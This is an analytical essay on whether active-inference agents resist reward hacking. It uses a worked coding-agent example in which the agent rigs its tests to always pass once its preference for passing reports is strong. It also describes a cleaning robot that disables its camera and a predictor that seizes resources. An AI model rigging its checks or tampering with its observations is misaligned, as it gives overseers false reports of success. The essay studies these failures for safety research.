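Unlike objectives that subtract a KL penalty or an effort cost from a reward, *active inference* has no separate reward. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed it as a theory of how animals perceive and act, and engineers have since used it to build artificial agents. An active-inference agent has a model of what it is likely to observe. Its goals are represented as observations it expects, and it acts to make them occur. Some researchers think such an agent would be less prone to reward hacking.

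### Beliefs, preferences and plans

A coding agent can't see directly whether its repair is correct. It sees only a test report. In active inference, the correctness of the repair is a *hidden state* s and the report is an *observation* o. The agent's *generative model* consists of its initial beliefs about the state, P(s), and the probability of each observation in each state, P(o|s). Ideally, the agent would revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each observation. This often takes too much computation, so it looks for approximate beliefs Q(s) that minimise the *variational free energy*,

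F = KL(Q(s)‖P(s)) − E_Q[ln P(o|s)].

The best Q explains the observation well without moving far from the initial beliefs. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) likens the first term to spending a computing budget, but that term measures only how far the beliefs move, not how much computation is used to move them.

The designer expresses the goal as another distribution, C(o), which gives high probability to the observations the agent should seek. A designer who already has a reward r can make C(o) proportional to exp(κ r(o)), where κ sets the strength of the preference.

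To choose a plan π, which here means a sequence of actions, the agent predicts the observations that each plan would produce and calculates the plan's *expected free energy*:

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL(Q(s|o,π)‖Q(s|π))].

The first part is the preference term, which is low if the plan probably leads to preferred observations. The second part subtracts the information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state. The agent picks the plan with the lowest G. Rearranging the formula gives

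G(π) = KL(Q(o|π)‖C(o)) + E[H(P(o|s))].

The first term, *risk*, is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. The second, *ambiguity*, is how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the state.

### A real test and a rigged one

Suppose the agent has finished a repair and thinks it is 80% likely to be correct. Its preferences assign a probability of 90% to a passing report and 10% to a failing one. It can either run the real tests, which pass exactly when the repair is correct, or rig the tests so that they always pass.

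- Real tests: the preference term is 0.8 × ln(1/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(1/0.1) ≈ 0.54 nats. The report settles whether the repair is correct, an information gain of 0.50 nats, so G is about 0.04.
- Rigged tests: the preference term is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats. The report reads the same whether or not the repair is correct, so the agent learns nothing and G is 0.11.

The agent runs the real tests, whereas an agent that maximised its chance of a passing report would rig them. But the difference in expected free energy, G, between the two options is small. In some versions of active inference, the agent chooses at random with probabilities proportional to exp(−G), and it would rig the tests 48% of the time.

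### How this differs from a KL penalty

The free-energy objective used in RLHF also contains a KL divergence, but the two formulas have little else in common:

| | Free-energy objective | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|
| What the KL divergence compares | The agent's policy with a reference policy | Predicted observations with preferred observations |
| What a divergence of zero means | The agent behaves as it did by default | The agent expects to see exactly what it prefers |
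| Where the goal appears | In a separate reward | In the preferred distribution |
| Value of information about hidden states | None, unless it leads to reward | Lowers G directly |

Unlike a KL penalty, expected free energy does not depend on how unusual an action is. It also does not penalize the use of time or tokens. On its own, it is therefore not a resource-aware objective.

### Why such agents might hack less

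Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, argue that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an active-inference agent tries to match a distribution, seeing each outcome about as often as its preferences specify. They treat reward as an observation like any other, and say that active inference bypasses the problem of badly designed rewards by using preferences. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) likewise says that active inference avoids a separate layer of reward design.

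Wen adds that agents which minimise surprise are naturally cautious, whereas reward maximisers exploit an imperfect reward. In Wen's view, seeking information also helps these cautious agents check and correct themselves.

In the position paper *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), Kiefer suggests that an objective with a set point, like the one that regulates body temperature, is more stable than a reward with no upper limit. In Kiefer's view, a "paperclip stabilizer" would be less threatening than a paperclip maximiser. Kiefer also expects an objective spread across many local computations to be at least slightly harder to hack than a single number.

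*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) points out that an active-inference agent can foresee dangerous states and plan around them without visiting them first. It says the same of reinforcement learning with a model of the environment, so this advantage comes from having a model.

### When matching becomes maximising

The coding agent's honesty depends on how strongly it prefers a passing report. If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, changing κ gives these results:

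| κ | Preferred share of passing reports | G, real tests | G, rigged tests | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.22 | Real |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.04 | 0.11 | Real |
| 2.9 | 95% | 0.14 | 0.05 | Rigged |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.43 | 0.01 | Rigged |

The agent switches to rigging when the preferred share passes about 92%. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. As κ grows without limit, any plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent picks the one that leaves its future states most varied.

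When an agent chooses again at every step, the standard method is guaranteed to maximise reward only when planning one step ahead, because it gives weight to later actions that the agent would not choose. A newer method, *sophisticated inference*, assumes that the agent will keep minimising expected free energy, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. The proofs assume that the agent knows how its environment works. Within these limits, sophisticated inference plans better but also comes closer to maximising reward, so it would exploit a flawed reward as fully as a reward maximiser would.

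A designer could keep κ low, but the agent would then avoid rigged success only because it avoids certain success of any kind. Suppose the preferred share is 90% and the agent could make its repair certain to be correct. The real tests would always pass and the agent would learn nothing from them, so G would be 0.11. That is the same as for rigging, and worse than the 0.04 for a repair with a 20% chance of being wrong. Few designers would want a coding agent to avoid certain success, though this behavior may suit a system that keeps a temperature within a range.

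Sajid and colleagues concede that the contrast with reward is "in one sense" false, because a reward can be read as the logarithm of a preference. They also concede that some reinforcement-learning algorithms match distributions too. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) states more broadly that any reinforcement-learning algorithm that meets the theory's descriptive assumptions can in principle be rewritten as active inference. If so, calling an agent active inference doesn't guarantee that it is safe, because some of the rewritten agents would hack their rewards as before.

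### Changing the observation instead of the world

An agent whose objective depends on what it observes can meet that objective by changing the world or by changing only what it observes. Kiefer gives the example of a cleaning robot that switches off its camera because its objective depends on detecting no mess. Kiefer also imagines a powerful text predictor that takes over resources to make its inputs easy to predict, and jokes in a footnote that polite people call this active inference.

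Curiosity keeps the coding agent from rigging the tests only while it has something to learn. If it runs the real tests and finds that the repair is broken, running them again would give a G of 2.30, against 0.11 for rigging them. At a preferred share of 90%, it will attempt a new repair if it thinks the attempt has at least a 74% chance of success. Otherwise it will rig the tests. The agents in CheatBench also cheated on tasks where their honest work kept failing.

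Da Costa and colleagues define preferences over hidden states, C(s), instead of observations, C(o). Under their formula, an agent that prefers correct code is indifferent between rigging the tests and running the real ones. Rigging doesn't repair the code, so the risk is 0.04 either way. The ambiguity is zero either way, because a report that always reads "pass" is perfectly predictable. A small saving in effort could therefore lead the agent to rig the tests. If the formula counted information gain separately, the agent would prefer the real tests, but only until it knew whether the code was correct.

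Preferences over states also require the agent's model to represent "correct code" as a separate state from "code that passes the tests", and building that distinction into the model is most of the original problem of specifying the goal.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) instead recommends addressing this kind of reward tampering, also called wireheading, with systems in which the agent can't control its reward signal. Active inference doesn't provide this separation, so a developer would have to build it, as with any other agent.

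### Preferences are a proxy too

*Active Inference* (2026), a paper on describing agency in AI systems, attributes an active-inference agent's unexpected behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in its model, never to its decision mechanism. Likewise, a reinforcement learner that perfectly maximises a bad reward has no fault in its decision mechanism. A preferred distribution that covers test reports but not the changelog is a proxy for what the company wants. Unless writing the changelog entry changes what the agent expects to see or learn, the expected free energy G is the same with or without it.

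Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) point out in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have paid little attention to how designers should choose an agent's preferences. They tested four choices in a 3-by-3 grid, where agents had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. *Hard* preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while *soft* preferences spread it according to distance from the goal. They tested each type with and without *goal shaping*, which sets a different preferred square for each step. They trained 10 agents of each kind for 200 episodes of five steps. The agents knew where they were but had to learn what their actions did, and only 6 of the 256 possible plans reached the goal.

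All the agents with hard preferences and goal shaping succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft preferences and goal shaping learned more slowly and still failed occasionally in later episodes. Without goal shaping, the success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents reaching the goal in most later episodes. Among the agents without shaping, those with soft preferences did slightly better than those with hard ones.

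The shaped agents learned less about their environment because they kept to one route, while the others discovered all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that knowing more routes might help if one were blocked, but they didn't test this.

The preferences in the experiment match the true goal, so it can't show how often agents hack. It shows that the designer's choice of preferences strongly affects behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that active inference avoids reward design. Goal shaping also risks agents pursuing intermediate targets instead of the goal, as the CoastRunners agent did when it kept circling the blocks.

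Sajid and colleagues reply that an agent can learn its preferences from experience, by coming to prefer the outcomes it finds it can achieve. The designer then does not need to write a reward, but no longer controls what the agent prefers. They acknowledge that the agent may settle into behaviour that looks "reward minimising" from the standpoint of reinforcement learning.

Wen proposes writing beliefs and preferences in ordinary language, so that people can inspect them, and passing them down from human values through a hierarchy of language-model agents. Readable preferences would make some errors easier to spot, but they can still be poor proxies. One of Wen's sample preferences asks for a simple solution that satisfies all test cases, and a short table of memorised answers might meet that description.

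Wen also expects the system to develop limits on effort. In one example, an agent that has spent 15 minutes and a million tokens on a puzzle puts it aside and moves on to the next. This may be a sensible use of resources, but if nobody returns to the puzzle, part of the task remains undone.

### What information gain is worth

Wen's claim about self-correction depends on what the agent seeks information about. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) note in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that the standard theory treats preferences as fixed. The agent can therefore learn that its repair is broken, but not that its designer also wanted a changelog entry. An agent uncertain about its designer's goals might ask about them, but standard active inference doesn't include that uncertainty.

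Kandemir and Çelikok study whether information gain helps an agent earn the reward it is given. They compare active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement-learning method that explores by adding a bonus to actions whose value is uncertain. They measure *regret*, which is how much less total reward an agent earns than one that knows the environment and acts optimally.

They prove that raw information gain does badly when the reward is fixed. After N tries of an action, the error in its estimated value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the information gain from another try shrinks in proportion to 1/N. After 100 tries, the error has fallen to a tenth of its initial size and the information gain to a hundredth. An agent that always takes the action with the best score can therefore abandon the optimal action too soon and never try it again. Its regret then grows in proportion to the number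 of episodes. Taking the square root of the information gain, with suitable scaling, corrects this, but the guarantee is still no better than that of the reinforcement-learning method.

Curiosity can also distract an agent from its goal. When the agent is curious about how hidden states produce observations, it can prefer a worse action merely because that action yields many different observations. A coding agent with this flaw might keep reading unfamiliar files instead of finishing the repair.

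The result changes when an adversary picks a new reward for each episode after seeing the agent's data. The regret of the corrected version of active inference then grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, while the regret of Bayes-UCBVI can grow almost linearly. Information about the environment remains useful whatever the next goal is. A developer who rewrites a reward after watching an agent exploit it also chooses goals from the agent's data, so exploring to learn about the environment might help an agent adapt to corrections. Kandemir and Çelikok don't study that case, and their agents pursue any reward they receive, even a flawed one.

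### Whether the hardware matters

Kiefer doubts that any objective, including free energy, is enough to prevent reward hacking. On this view, living things maximise entropy within the constraints of their bodies, and random physical fluctuations in their cells contribute directly to what they believe and want. A digital computer suppresses such fluctuations so that its code runs exactly. Kiefer compares it to a sign made of flaming letters, where the fire does not depend on what the letters spell. Kiefer concludes that a simulated agent has no motives of its own and no grounds for questioning its cost function, and expects it to hack its reward whenever it can. On this account, genuine motivation would require hardware whose physical dynamics directly carry out the agent's reasoning, as some experimental analogue computers are beginning to do.

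This is a philosophical position, and Kiefer offers no experiment to support it. Humans are a difficult case for it because their brains have the required physics, yet Kiefer's examples of human reward hacking include drug use and addiction to electrical brain stimulation. Kiefer regards these as pathological exceptions. An agent that can question its goals might also abandon good ones. Kiefer concedes that even plankton would count as "deeply aligned" with humans on this account, and that agreement about particular values takes more than the right physics. If Kiefer is right, an active-inference agent's objective gives it little protection against reward hacking when it runs on ordinary chips.

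### No direct comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared how often active-inference agents and reward maximisers hack the same flawed objective. The claim that active inference reduces hacking therefore rests on argument. Wen describes the framework's predictions as hypothetical and calls for comparisons with reinforcement learning on shared safety measures.

The existing comparisons of active inference with reinforcement learning did not include a proxy that differed from the true reward, so they did not measure reward hacking. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) compared the reward that agents earned in three standard control tasks. Active inference eventually did better than two reinforcement-learning methods at balancing a pole and at swinging up a jointed arm, but a simple reinforcement-learning method clearly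 beat it at landing a spacecraft. Sajid and colleagues removed the reward from a small grid game and found that active-inference agents continued to explore, as did Bayesian reinforcement learners.

A fair comparison would derive the active inference agent's preferences from the same proxy reward that the reward maximiser uses, and would vary κ. Testing only a weak preference would favour active inference, since a reward maximiser under light optimisation pressure may not hack either. Researchers would also need to record how much of the real task each agent completed, because an agent that accepts failing a fifth of the time may hack less only because it optimises less.
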